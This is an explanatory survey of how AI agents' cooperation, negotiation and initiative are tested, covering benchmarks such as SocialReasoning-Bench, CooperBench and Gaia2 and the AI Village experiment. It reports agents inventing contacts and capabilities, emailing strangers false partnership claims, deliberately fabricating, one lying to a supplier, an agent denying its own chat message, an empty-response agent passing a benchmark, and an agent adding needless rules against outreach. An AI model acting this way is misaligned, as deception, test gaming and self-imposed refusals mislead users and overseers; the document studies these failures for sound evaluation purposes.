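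Guiding someone takes less persuasion than bargaining. Even the anxious librarian wants the phone to work, so the agent has to be clear and patient but doesn't have to offer anything in return.

### Judging a negotiation by its result

Early tests of social skill relied heavily on ratings of conversations. SOTOPIA (2023) had agents play characters in social situations, and an LLM judge rated how well they achieved their goals, how believable they were and several other qualities. AgentSense (2024) built its situations from scripts and also tested whether an agent could work out what other characters were keeping private.

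A judge may rate a friendly conversation highly without noticing that its result suits nobody. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses SOTOPIA's ratings only as a secondary measure. Its own test, HICO-Bench, checks the plan that two agents agree on. For example, if one person must leave dinner by eight and the other can't eat nuts, a good plan satisfies both. The conversation must also support the plan, so a lucky guess at a suitable restaurant isn't enough.

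### SocialReasoning-Bench

A workable agreement can still give one side nearly everything. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) measures how much an agent obtains for its user in two kinds of negotiation.

In the calendar task, another person's agent requests a meeting. The user's agent has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user values each time slot. The other person's preferences are the reverse, so the user's best slot is that person's worst. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the opening request always clashes with something on the user's calendar.

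In the purchase task, a buyer's agent negotiates the price of one product. The buyer has a secret maximum price, and the seller has a lower secret minimum. The seller's opening price is always above the buyer's maximum, so accepting it would be worse for the buyer than walking away.

The first measure, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent secures. It is 1 for the user's best possible agreement and 0 for the other side's best. For a purchase:

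*outcome optimality* = (buyer's maximum − agreed price) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

If the buyer would pay up to £100 and the seller would accept £80, a price of £95 scores 5/20, or 0.25, for the buyer. The calendar task is scored the same way. If both people are free at ten, two and half past four, and Priya values these slots at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, a meeting at two scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.57.

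An agent can get a good result by luck if the other side happens to offer one. The second measure, due diligence, therefore checks the agent's conduct. At each decision, a program works out what a reasonable agent would do, such as consulting the calendar, opening with the user's favourite slot or holding out before making a concession. The score is the share of decisions in which the agent did the same. Microsoft combines the two measures into four categories:

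| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 0.5 or higher | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each negotiated against Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning, which always made the first proposal. A negotiation could last up to ten rounds.

The agents nearly always reached an agreement. In purchases, however, all four models scored close to zero on outcome because they paid nearly the highest price their users could accept. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of purchases, while the other three were ineffective in roughly 90%, which means they usually followed the reasonable steps but still got a bad price.

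The models did better on the calendar tasks. All of them were robust in more than half of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90%. Yet Microsoft also reports that the agents settled below the midpoint on average. If Gemini scored at least 0.5 in 90% of tasks, its average was at least 0.45, so it wasn't far below the midpoint. In one of its worse negotiations, GPT-4.1 accepted the first time proposed, although its user already had a meeting then.

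Telling the agents to consult every source and press for the best result helped, but not enough. GPT-5.4 improved most, gaining 0.21 on calendar outcomes and 0.12 on purchases, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. When the other side tried to manipulate them, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly refused calendar requests, and the other three models' calendar outcomes worsened substantially.

### What the purchase scores measure

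Gemini 3 Flash was both a buyer and the seller, which makes the near-zero purchase scores weaker evidence that the models can't bargain. It obtained almost nothing as a buyer, so the same model obtained almost everything as the seller, even with less reasoning. The seller must therefore have had a large advantage in this set-up, perhaps because it always named the first price. A tester could measure this advantage by letting each model play both sides and varying who names the first price.

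It is also unclear how well a reasonable buyer could have done. The three ineffective models mostly did what Microsoft's reasonable-agent program recommended but earned their users very little. Running that program as the buyer would show whether the models applied a good strategy badly or whether the strategy itself was poor.

Users don't always want a perfect outcome score. The score is 1 only when the other side gets the worst deal it would accept, while an even split scores 0.5. Someone scheduling a meeting with a senior colleague may accept a worse slot to protect the relationship. Microsoft acknowledges that its measures don't account for relationships and that every negotiation in the test is a one-off between two parties.

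Training can reduce the habit of accepting the first offer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models on bargaining games. Before one model practised scheduling meetings, 92% of its negotiations ended with a meeting booked, but only 16% secured the user's favourite slot, and 63% gave the user no value. It learned through practice to reject poor slots and propose better ones.

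Scheduling can test either cooperation or bargaining, depending on the preferences the designer gives the participants. In *CalBench* (2026), agents with private calendars cooperate to find times that disrupt everyone as little as possible. The benchmark compares their solution with the best one available to a planner that can see every calendar.

### Could one agent have done it all?

A team of agents can succeed without any social ability. One strong agent may do all the work while the others only send it encouraging messages, or the team may win because several agents together do more thinking than one. A tester can check for both by giving the whole job to a single agent.

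*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 652 programming tasks. Two agents each receive one feature to add to the same program, without seeing the other's instructions. They work separately but can exchange messages at any time. The features are compatible, but they usually affect overlapping code, so the agents have to agree on who changes what. The researchers then merge the agents' changes and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features.

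Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent. Talking to each other reduced conflicts between their code changes but didn't improve their success rate. Agents ignored questions, sent messages too late, broke promises about which code they would change, and made wrong assumptions about what their partners were doing.

Later results show that a team's organisation matters a great deal:

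| Model | One agent | Two equal partners | Better-organised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (September 2026) | 55% | 28% | 60% |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from the project's own website, CooperBench (2026). The organised team had a shared task list, a shared notepad and a leader who combined the work. In a smaller experiment, the team succeeded on 31 of 50 tasks with the notepad and 15 of 46 without it. Without a leader, the two partners submitted identical code in 32% of cases. Typically, each had copied the other's changes and one feature had disappeared.

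The Claude figures come from *Relic* (2026), whose organised team had no permanent leader. They cover only 47 tasks, and the team beat a single agent by just two, which could easily be chance. Its lead over the ordinary pair, 28 successes to 13, is much more convincing. Since the model was the same, poor organisation must account for many of the pair's failures. But the researchers designed the better organisation, so the team's success doesn't show that the agents could have organised themselves.

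A fair solo test also gives the single agent as much computation as the whole team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two with equal amounts of reasoning on questions that require several linked facts, and single agents matched or beat the teams. *PACE* (2026) describes a larger study of 260 configurations, in which teams helped less as the underlying model improved and did worse than a single agent once the model's own score passed about 45%.

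### Splitting the information

Matching the computation doesn't force the agents to cooperate, but a tester can do so by giving each agent information that the others need. In one version, which psychologists call a hidden profile, everyone in a group knows facts that favour a mediocre option, and each member also knows something different that counts against it or favours a better one. The group can choose correctly only by combining these private facts.

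*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways of connecting agents using HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems in which no agent starts with all the facts needed to find the right answer. In a problem of this kind, three assistants might be choosing a conference venue. All three know that the Grand is cheap and central, but only one knows that its lift is broken, only another knows that a speaker uses a wheelchair, and only the third knows that the Royal is accessible and within budget. None of them can see alone why the Royal is the right choice.

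People also find this difficult, so low scores on such a test are not unique to language models. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of experiments in which human groups spent far more time discussing what everyone already knew than what only one member knew. These groups were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

Splitting information also makes a task harder in a way that has nothing to do with cooperation, because someone has to put the pieces together. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separated the two difficulties with mazes. They tested 32 models in three conditions:

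- One agent sees the whole maze.
- One agent sees two copies of the maze, each with a different half of the squares hidden.
- Two copies of the agent each see one of these half-hidden mazes and have to agree on every move.

The second condition measures how well an agent combines two half-hidden maps, so a further drop in the third can be attributed to working with another agent. About a third of the models did worse with the two half-hidden maps than with one complete map. Nearly all did even worse in the third condition, where they had to work with a copy of themselves.

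One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because one gave coordinates row first and the other column first. The start and the goal had the same coordinates either way, so the mismatch went unnoticed. OpenAI's o3 did better by opening with a precise description of how it would refer to squares. When a stronger model wrote the first few messages and a weaker one took over, much of the gap between them disappeared. Agreeing on how to describe the maze seems to have been a large part of the problem for these models.

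### Enforcing the roles

Instructions often give each agent a role but don't stop it from doing the other agents' jobs. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restricting what each agent can read and change. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit files. An executor edits the files but sees only a short brief, and a verifier checks the result against the requirements. Some essential details appear only in the full requirements, so the planner has to pass them on.

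The researchers compared the team with a solo agent that has full access and with a restricted agent that has only the executor's access. From the three scores they calculated a Teamwork Necessity Index:

*index* = (team − restricted) / (solo − restricted)

If the solo agent scores 80%, the restricted agent 30% and the team 60%, the index is 30/50, or 0.6, meaning the team recovered 60% of what the restricted agent lost by not seeing the requirements. The researchers left out tasks where the solo and restricted agents scored almost the same, since they barely required the missing information.

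Enforcing the roles hardly changed how often teams succeeded, but it reduced the number of times verifiers tried to edit the code, from 256 when only the instructions separated the roles to 72 when the system enforced them. The success rates alone didn't show that many verifiers were doing the executor's job. Verifiers also did their own job poorly. When they gave a verdict, they approved 49% of the work that failed the automatic tests.

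Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores, 37.8% as a team and 35.6% alone. In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, teams beat the solo agent by 15.7 points on the 20% of tasks where it had done worst, but trailed it by 6.8 to 10.1 points on the 60% where it had done best. Chance probably exaggerates this pattern, because a solo agent that was unlucky on a task would tend to do better on a second attempt, even without teammates. Running the solo agent again would show how much of the teams' gain came from this effect.

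The rules of some games divide information between the players. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints, so even a clever player can't do well while ignoring their partner. According to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the strongest coding agents averaged up to 21.93 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 17.5 and 13.33 for earlier methods based on language models. Weaker models scored lower.

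The agents also played with a separate Hanabi program, which matters because copies of one model may interpret a hint the same way without learning anything about each other. They did significantly better with this program than methods designed for cooperating with unfamiliar partners did, although those methods scored higher when playing with partners of their own kind. Hanabi partners still share a goal, so a player gains by giving an honest hint, whereas the seller in Microsoft's test would lose money by revealing the lowest price it would accept.

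## Open-ended goals in a shared workspace: the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village have to work out much more for themselves than in most tests of cooperation and negotiation, which fix the task, the partners and the rules in advance. The charity Sage has run the project since April 2025 through its research initiative AI Digest. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and all of them share a group chat. They pursue broad goals, such as raising money for charity, that require all three properties at once. The agents have to notice replies and problems, plan steps that nobody gave them, and deal with each other and the public, including real people they invite to events.

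### How the Village works

Before each action, an agent sees its own notes, recent chat messages, a record of its latest actions and a screenshot of its computer. It can then click on the screen, run a command or post in the chat.

After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write notes for later, then starts a new session with them. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them and can lose something important. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith mentions agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never post again. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so a mistake in them can persist for months.

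The organisers announced a new goal every one to four weeks in 2025, and usually every week by mid-2026. At first anyone watching online could write in the chat, but the organisers closed it to the public in summer 2025. By June 2026 they typically sent the agents one to four steering messages a week, and the agents needed approval before contacting people who hadn't contacted them first.

The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. In the 2026 essay *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, counts 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

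### Two charity drives

The first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as possible for it. The four original agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. The organisers later replaced all except Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer models. On the first day, the agents chose Helen Keller International, opened a donation page and set up a Twitter account.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the most effective work. It posted regularly on Twitter, sent a press release and held a public question-and-answer session. o1 took on the Reddit work, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the organisers never discovered. The agents also wrote so many planning documents and progress reports that the organisers had to urge them to do something else.

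Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that after 30 days the agents had raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Some people in the chat helped the agents by solving technical problems, while others hindered them by asking them to play Wordle or watch cat videos.

In spring 2026 the organisers set the same goal again for much more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These agents built a 29-page website, made two videos and wrote a trivia game, but raised only $510 for Doctors Without Borders.

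Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, mainly blames a loss of human interest. People who followed the agents' progress had supplied most of the donations in 2025, and in 2026 they could no longer join the chat. An AI-run fundraiser was also less of a novelty. The two drives differed in other ways too:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Could the public write in the chat? | Yes | No |
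| Could agents contact strangers freely? | Yes | No, they needed approval |
| Had AI agents run such a drive before? | No | Yes |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |

The organisers' ban on unsolicited outreach affected the agents' plans. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, a campaign post by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), describes a "major pivot" after the ban. So the totals don't show that the newer models were worse fundraisers, or how much better they would have done under the old conditions. A fair comparison would run old and new models under the same rules, although it couldn't repeat the novelty of the first drive. Chance also matters when the sums are this small. The 2026 money came from 17 donors, and one more gift of $1,500 would have put that year ahead.

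The agents also made some poor choices. They aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which are unlikely to donate. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The set-up may have encouraged this focus on other agents, because the Village agents had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village and couldn't freely approach people. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor what was going on. Kozobarich adds that the agents put more work into proving that donations were safe than into finding donors.

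They responded better to corrections. For weeks they believed that the previous year's total was $232, and were celebrating beating it when an organiser gave them the real figure. They immediately raised their target to more than $2,000. This account comes from AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, which includes a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and warns that it may contain errors.

### An event for a hundred people

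The organisers let the agents choose the second goal. The agents wanted to write an interactive story, and when the organisers hinted that this was unambitious, they added a suggestion from Twitter. The goal became "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person".

OpenAI's model o3 took on finding a venue and invented a budget for it. In 26 days it emailed one venue, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed three and Claude Opus 4, which joined later, emailed four. One of the venues would have cost $7,500. When the agents considered phoning instead, o3 insisted that it had a phone. The organisers eventually told the agents to stop looking and pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

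The worst mistake involved a contact list of 93 people, which o3 had also made up. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days searching for the contacts, even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with only the other agents and the organisers' help desk.

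The search took more than eight of the 48 hours that the Village spent on this goal. It probably lasted so long because the agents had written the list into their notes. Each agent could read about the list there and hear about it from the other three, so there seemed to be plenty of evidence for it, even though all of that evidence came from o3's invention.

Meanwhile, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a sign-up form, fixed it when someone reported a fault, and found a volunteer host, Larissa Schiavo, by asking on Twitter. On June 18, 2025, 23 people came to the park, listened to the story and voted on what should happen next. When someone noticed a problem with the slides during the performance, Claude Opus 4 corrected the story.

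Claude Opus 4 also tried to order cheese pizza for the guests. A few minutes later, some arrived from a nearby running group that happened to have leftovers. A grader who checked only that the agent had tried to order pizza and that the guests received some would have recorded a success.

In June 2026 the organisers gave a group of newer agents the goal "Organize an event!", this time with Schiavo assigned to help. She offered a choice of two venues, signed the rental agreement and did the shopping. The agents wrote the schedule, prepared the printed materials and built web apps for the guests. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street number before it went on the flyers. Claude Fable 5 tested the materials by playing a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help, and found an activity that the guest couldn't complete alone.

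More than 70 people signed up, but only 15 came. The agents had prepared well for the event but struggled to keep up with it. AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, which also relies on a machine-written summary, reports several delays. When Schiavo gave the opening cue, Claude Opus 4.8 was condensing its notes and took 69 seconds to respond. Kimi K2.6 went silent during another live sequence, so Claude Opus 4.8 covered for it. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent called it a utility knife, another called it cloth or a strap, and a third saw a blank white rectangle.

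### The 2025 record

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the organisers gave 19 models 16 goals between April and December 2025. After the chat closed to the public, the agents made about $200 selling merchandise and gained 98 subscribers to a blog in a week. They also recruited 39 people for a psychology experiment, but forgot to include the conditions they were supposed to compare.

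Some agents abandoned their goals. o3 and GPT-5 spent weeks on spreadsheets instead of their assigned work. Gemini 2.5 Pro believed for two weeks that it was trapped, when it was only clicking in the wrong places, and it published a plea for help.

The agents caused more trouble for other people when they worked hard. While trying to reduce poverty and promote a puzzle game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, but only dozens got through because the other addresses didn't exist. Most of the emails contained false claims, for example that charities had partnered with the agents or that people were already using the game.

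One of these claims grew over time. The agents had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International politely turned it down. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the website was useful and recorded it as such in their notes for future emails. They later told people that Heifer was using the website to check whether more than 100 million people were eligible. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, GPT-5 also made false claims about Heifer but sent only seven emails, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones.

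The organisers looked for signs of deliberate lying in 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Agents also invented things without expressing any intention to deceive, and the 64 cases don't include those.

Models from late 2025 did better. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8 games and made 8 exhibits. GPT-5.2 didn't abandon its goals for spreadsheets as o3 had, and Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks. However, the number of games and exhibits measures output and is weak evidence of quality. GPT-5.2 also joined late in the year, so it had fewer chances to go wrong.

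### Findings from 2026

False beliefs still spread among the newer agents. For one 2026 goal, they built a video game together while secret saboteurs among them tried to slip references to eggs into the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 mistook untidy spacing in GPT-5's code for a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Another time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped log, but other agents began to doubt the log instead of the denial.

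A group can also correct an agent's false belief. By July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had run for more than 1,400 hours and believed that a hostile intelligence was interfering with its computer. The organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the agents talked Gemini out of this belief in nine minutes, and that the correction was still in Gemini's notes a week later. Gemini began to accept the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them, and it now blamed its misclicks on bugs.

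Agents also differed in how readily they accepted each other's proposals. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a post from the organisers after OpenAI's August report, describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing to support a performance measure that DeepSeek-V3.2 had invented. But Claude Opus 4.7 instantly agreed to an inadequate specification that GPT-5.5 wrote when the agents had to design their own leader. In January, the GPT agents had left an election for Village leader to work on the election's infrastructure.

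Some newer agents became too cautious about contacting anyone. One GPT-5.6 agent, Luna, filled its notes with rules against sending messages, although its goal was to reach out to other AI agents. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, reports that in August Claude Opus 4.5 suspected an attempt to manipulate it when someone offered to help repay another agent's loan of play money.

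### Which property does each episode show?

Real work rarely tests one property at a time, so it is often unclear what caused a success or failure:

| Episode | Closest property | Why the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 takes 69 seconds to answer a cue | Reactivity | The harness makes agents stop to condense their notes |
| The 2026 fundraisers correct their target | Reactivity | An organiser pointed out the mistake, so they didn't have to notice it |
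| o3 emails one venue in 26 days | Pro-activeness | It may have struggled to operate its computer |
| GPT-5 works on spreadsheets instead of its goal | Pro-activeness | It may have believed the spreadsheets served the goal |
| Claude Fable 5 tests materials as a shy guest | Pro-activeness | It also had to imagine another person's needs |
| Four agents search for the 93 contacts | Social ability | They also ignored corrections and trusted faulty notes |
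| Claude agents send false claims to strangers | Social ability | They showed plenty of initiative |
| Agents help Gemini 2.5 Pro | Social ability | The organisers asked them to help |

The contact list is the hardest to classify. A tester could put the same false note in the memory of an agent working alone and then tell it the list doesn't exist. If it keeps searching, the agent has trouble responding to corrections even without other agents. If it stops when alone but keeps searching in a group, the other agents' influence is the more likely cause.

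An agent can also prepare to react quickly and still achieve nothing. For a forecasting project, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs to respond within five seconds of GPT-5 posting a link, but the link never came, as AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* recounts. DeepSeek needed to take the initiative and get the data some other way.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the opposite problem during the first charity drive. It showed initiative by deciding to thank donors because this encourages further donations, but then it wrote the email and made up an address to send it to. A test that scored only the final result would give it no credit for the idea.

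### Existence proofs and measured rates

Tekofsky calls the events of the Village "existence proofs". An existence proof shows that something can happen, and one well-documented case is enough. The party in Dolores Park shows that agents from mid-2025, with people helping, could bring 23 people together. To measure how often something happens, a tester needs to know how many times it could have happened, and usually has to repeat the attempt under similar conditions.

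The Village has run most of its goals only once, and a single success doesn't rule out a success rate as low as 5%. The organisers accepted this limit from the start. In a discussion of *Season Recap of the Village*, one of them explained that they were doing "a single canonical village run" instead of repeating experiments, because they wanted to make AI's current abilities easier for people to see.

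Even the 300 emails are a smaller sample than they seem, because an agent that writes one false claim into its notes can repeat it in every later email. If 100 emails contain the same invented partnership, the tester has observed one invention repeated 99 times, which gives little evidence of how often the model would invent something from a fresh start.

The organisers list other reasons for caution:

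- One instance of each model. Each agent has a single history, so its habits may come from its notes and not from the model. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded its misclicks as system errors and then expected more of them. A fresh copy might not have done this.
- Interference. A strong agent can lose hours because a weaker one misleads it. Sharing information can also help. In a contest to play computer games, agents scored higher when they copied each other's choice of game, and in reruns without a shared chat they stuck with the first game they tried.
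- Screen control. Many failures came from misclicking, and the same models might have done better with direct commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a single product for sale.

The general-purpose harness seems to be a smaller problem. The organisers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code for four months and noticed no major difference in competence. A harness built for a particular job could still produce better results.

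The organisers have also given Village goals to single agents a few times, and the single agents were typically about as effective as the whole group. The group's successes therefore don't show that the agents needed each other. In controlled tests, single agents also often matched or beat teams.

A single case can still be enough to act on. The organisers didn't need to know how often agents send misleading or unwanted messages before requiring approval for outreach. Drawing a conclusion from the absence of a failure is riskier. The organisers reported in August 2026 that they had not caught a Claude agent cheating, but nobody can calculate a cheating rate from that without knowing how many opportunities each agent had.

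Other researchers may be able to measure how often some of these behaviours occur. AI Digest has released more than a year of the agents' records, and its *Interactive AI explainers* page offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing them. The *AI Village* page from MATS, a research training programme, invites participants to run experimental versions of the Village to test specific hypotheses. Participants could start many copies of the agents from just before o3 mentioned its list and count how often the false belief spreads. The party would be harder to repeat, because the same 23 people have already heard about it.

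## Scoring open-ended tests and explaining failures

The AI Village's records show what agents did with broad goals. A tester has to grade many runs by the same standard to find out how often agents succeed, but the broad goals that test initiative best are the hardest to grade.

Open-ended requests are harder to grade automatically than specific ones. Suppose Priya asks her assistant to book a table for six at a particular restaurant at seven on Friday for her colleague Ben's leaving dinner. A program can grade the result by checking the restaurant's bookings. If she says only "give Ben a good send-off", the assistant might arrange a dinner, collect messages from former colleagues or organise a football match. A tester can grade quickly by listing the acceptable send-offs in advance, but will then fail an assistant that thinks of a better one. Accepting any good send-off avoids this problem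 but requires the tester to judge every run individually.

A task can set a broad goal without listing the steps or criteria, but the grader should not require something the agent has no way to know. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a grader that assumes a file path the task never mentions. Such a task tests how well the agent guesses. "Give Ben a good send-off" would have the same fault if the grader secretly required a dinner.

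### Four ways to grade

Each common grading method makes characteristic mistakes:

| Method | What it may wrongly accept | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Check the final state | A good result reached by luck or by unacceptable means | A good result the tester didn't list |
| Check the actions | The expected actions, taken for the wrong reasons | Different actions that work equally well |
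| Give an LLM judge a rubric | Work that only looks right | Good work that the judge misreads |
| Measure a raw outcome, such as money | Luck or cheating | A sensible decision that turned out badly |

A final-state check lets the agent use any method, but sometimes an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found this problem in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. That agent scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

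An LLM judge can give credit for an idea that nobody anticipated, but it may be inconsistent. *Veritas* (2026) examined the judge used by MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, on 500 tasks. The judge gave different verdicts on identical input in 72 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase in 47. Judges can also overlook actions that the user never approved, as they seemed to do in Proactivity-Gym. The best remedy is to run the judge more than once on the same input and to compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs, which requires paying people for the labels.

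Scoring an agent by how much money it makes avoids the need to list acceptable methods, but the agent can make money dishonestly, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it lied to a supplier in Vending-Bench. Zhu and colleagues advise choosing a measure that closely tracks the reasoning being tested, so that an agent can't score well without that reasoning. Profit only partly meets this standard because it also depends on luck and on how the simulation sets demand.

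A tester can combine methods if they report each method's results separately. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) replaces a single pass-or-fail result with three scores for using tools correctly, completing the task and producing the right outcome. For Ben's send-off, a program could check the spending and the bookings, a judge could rate the plan, and the guests could say whether they enjoyed it. However, the tester then has to build and check three graders instead of one.

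### How Gaia2's verifier works

Gaia2 checks actions. For each scenario, annotators wrote the shortest list of changes to the phone that would complete the task. The verifier ignores everything the agent reads, so an agent can search fifty emails or five without affecting its result. It then compares the agent's changes with the reference list:

1. It counts how often the agent used each tool that changes something. The counts must match the reference exactly.
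2. It pairs each reference action with one of the agent's. Details such as an email's identification number must be identical, while an LLM judge decides whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent.
3. It checks that the agent respected dependencies. If one action relies on another, the agent must do them in that order, but it can do independent actions in any order.
4. If the reference specifies a delay, it checks that the agent acted between 5 seconds early and 25 seconds late.
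5. It passes the run only if every reference action has a match.

Suppose the reference adds a dinner to the calendar, then emails an invitation to Tom and another to Maria. An agent can email Maria before Tom and use its own wording and still pass, but it fails if it sends the invitations before adding the dinner.

When a scenario has several turns, the verifier can check each turn as it ends, and the simulation continues only if the agent passes. This saves computation but doesn't show whether an agent that failed early would have recovered.

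Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. They compared it with an LLM judge that saw all the agent's actions and the same criteria but had to reach a verdict in one go. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| LLM judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

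The LLM judge had a precision of 53%, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. Both graders used the same model, so the verifier's improvement came from dividing the work into small checks and leaving most of them to ordinary code. The verifier also agreed with people 96% of the time when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead of Llama.

However, the people labelled each run with the verdict the verifier was supposed to give. The 98% therefore shows that the verifier applies its rules reliably, but it is much weaker evidence that those rules recognise every good solution.

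### Can an unforeseen solution pass?

Gaia2's verifier accepts unforeseen ways of finding information, ordering independent steps and wording messages, but the agent must make the same set of changes as the reference solution. An agent fails if it invites Tom and Maria in a single email when the reference contains two, or if it sends an extra reminder, however helpful. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier assumes no other action would do equally well, and that an agent fails if it sends a message through the wrong one of the phone's two messaging apps.

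To limit this problem, the user states preferences clearly in the request. This makes the grading fairer, but it also lowers the level of the goal, because the agent has fewer choices to make. The strictness does help when an agent adds an event in the wrong place and then corrects it. The final state is the same as if the agent had got it right the first time, so only an action check can detect the mistake. This matters if the mistake could have done harm before the agent noticed it.

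For tests that check the final state, Zhu and colleagues recommend listing every state that a successful agent could reach. This is practical for booking a flight but not for organizing a good send-off. For broader goals, it is probably best to grade automatically, have people review the failures, and add any good solutions they find to the reference solutions. The tester then has to regrade earlier agents too, or later ones will have an unfair advantage.

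*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failures on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, nine of 168 runs were wrongly marked as failures. The task contributors had to go through the agents' steps and output files to find these errors, so this kind of checking takes many hours of expert time.

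If reviewers check only the failed runs, they can only raise scores, because they never find the runs that should have failed but passed. In a fair review, they also check a sample of the runs that passed.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose the assistant arranges a dinner for Ben and nobody comes. Several different failures could lead to this same result. The assistant may have missed an email saying that Ben was leaving a day early (perception), or read the email but booked the table before asking who was free (planning). It may also have sent an invitation without the restaurant's name (communication), or entered the wrong month in the booking form (tool use).

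Reading the log is the most direct way to tell these apart. El Filali and Bedar say that reviewing runs by hand and sorting the failures into types is usually the most important part of an evaluation. But it is slow, and one run often contains several mistakes. If the assistant missed the email and also entered the wrong month, the log alone may not show whether correcting only one mistake would have filled the table.

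A controlled comparison can test a suspected cause of a failure by changing one thing and running the task again. Gaia2's instant mode removes the time the model spends thinking, and a solo baseline removes the other agents. The tester could also give the assistant Ben's email and see whether it then succeeds. Each suspected cause requires at least one more set of runs.

### Dividing the credit between modules

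If a harness splits an agent into modules, the tester can swap them individually. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced CapaBench, a benchmark that does this with modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. At first, a small model, Llama 3 8B, runs all four. The researchers then use the model they want to test to run some or all of the modules, and measure the success rate of each of the 16 combinations.

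The difficulty is that a module's value depends on the others. Good planning is worth little if the agent can't carry out the plan. CapaBench therefore uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It adds the modules in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the score when it joins. In symbols, the contribution of module *i* is:

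*φ*ᵢ = sum over all *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of modules, *S* is any group of upgraded modules that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is its size and *v* is the success rate. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the modules in *S* come before *i*.

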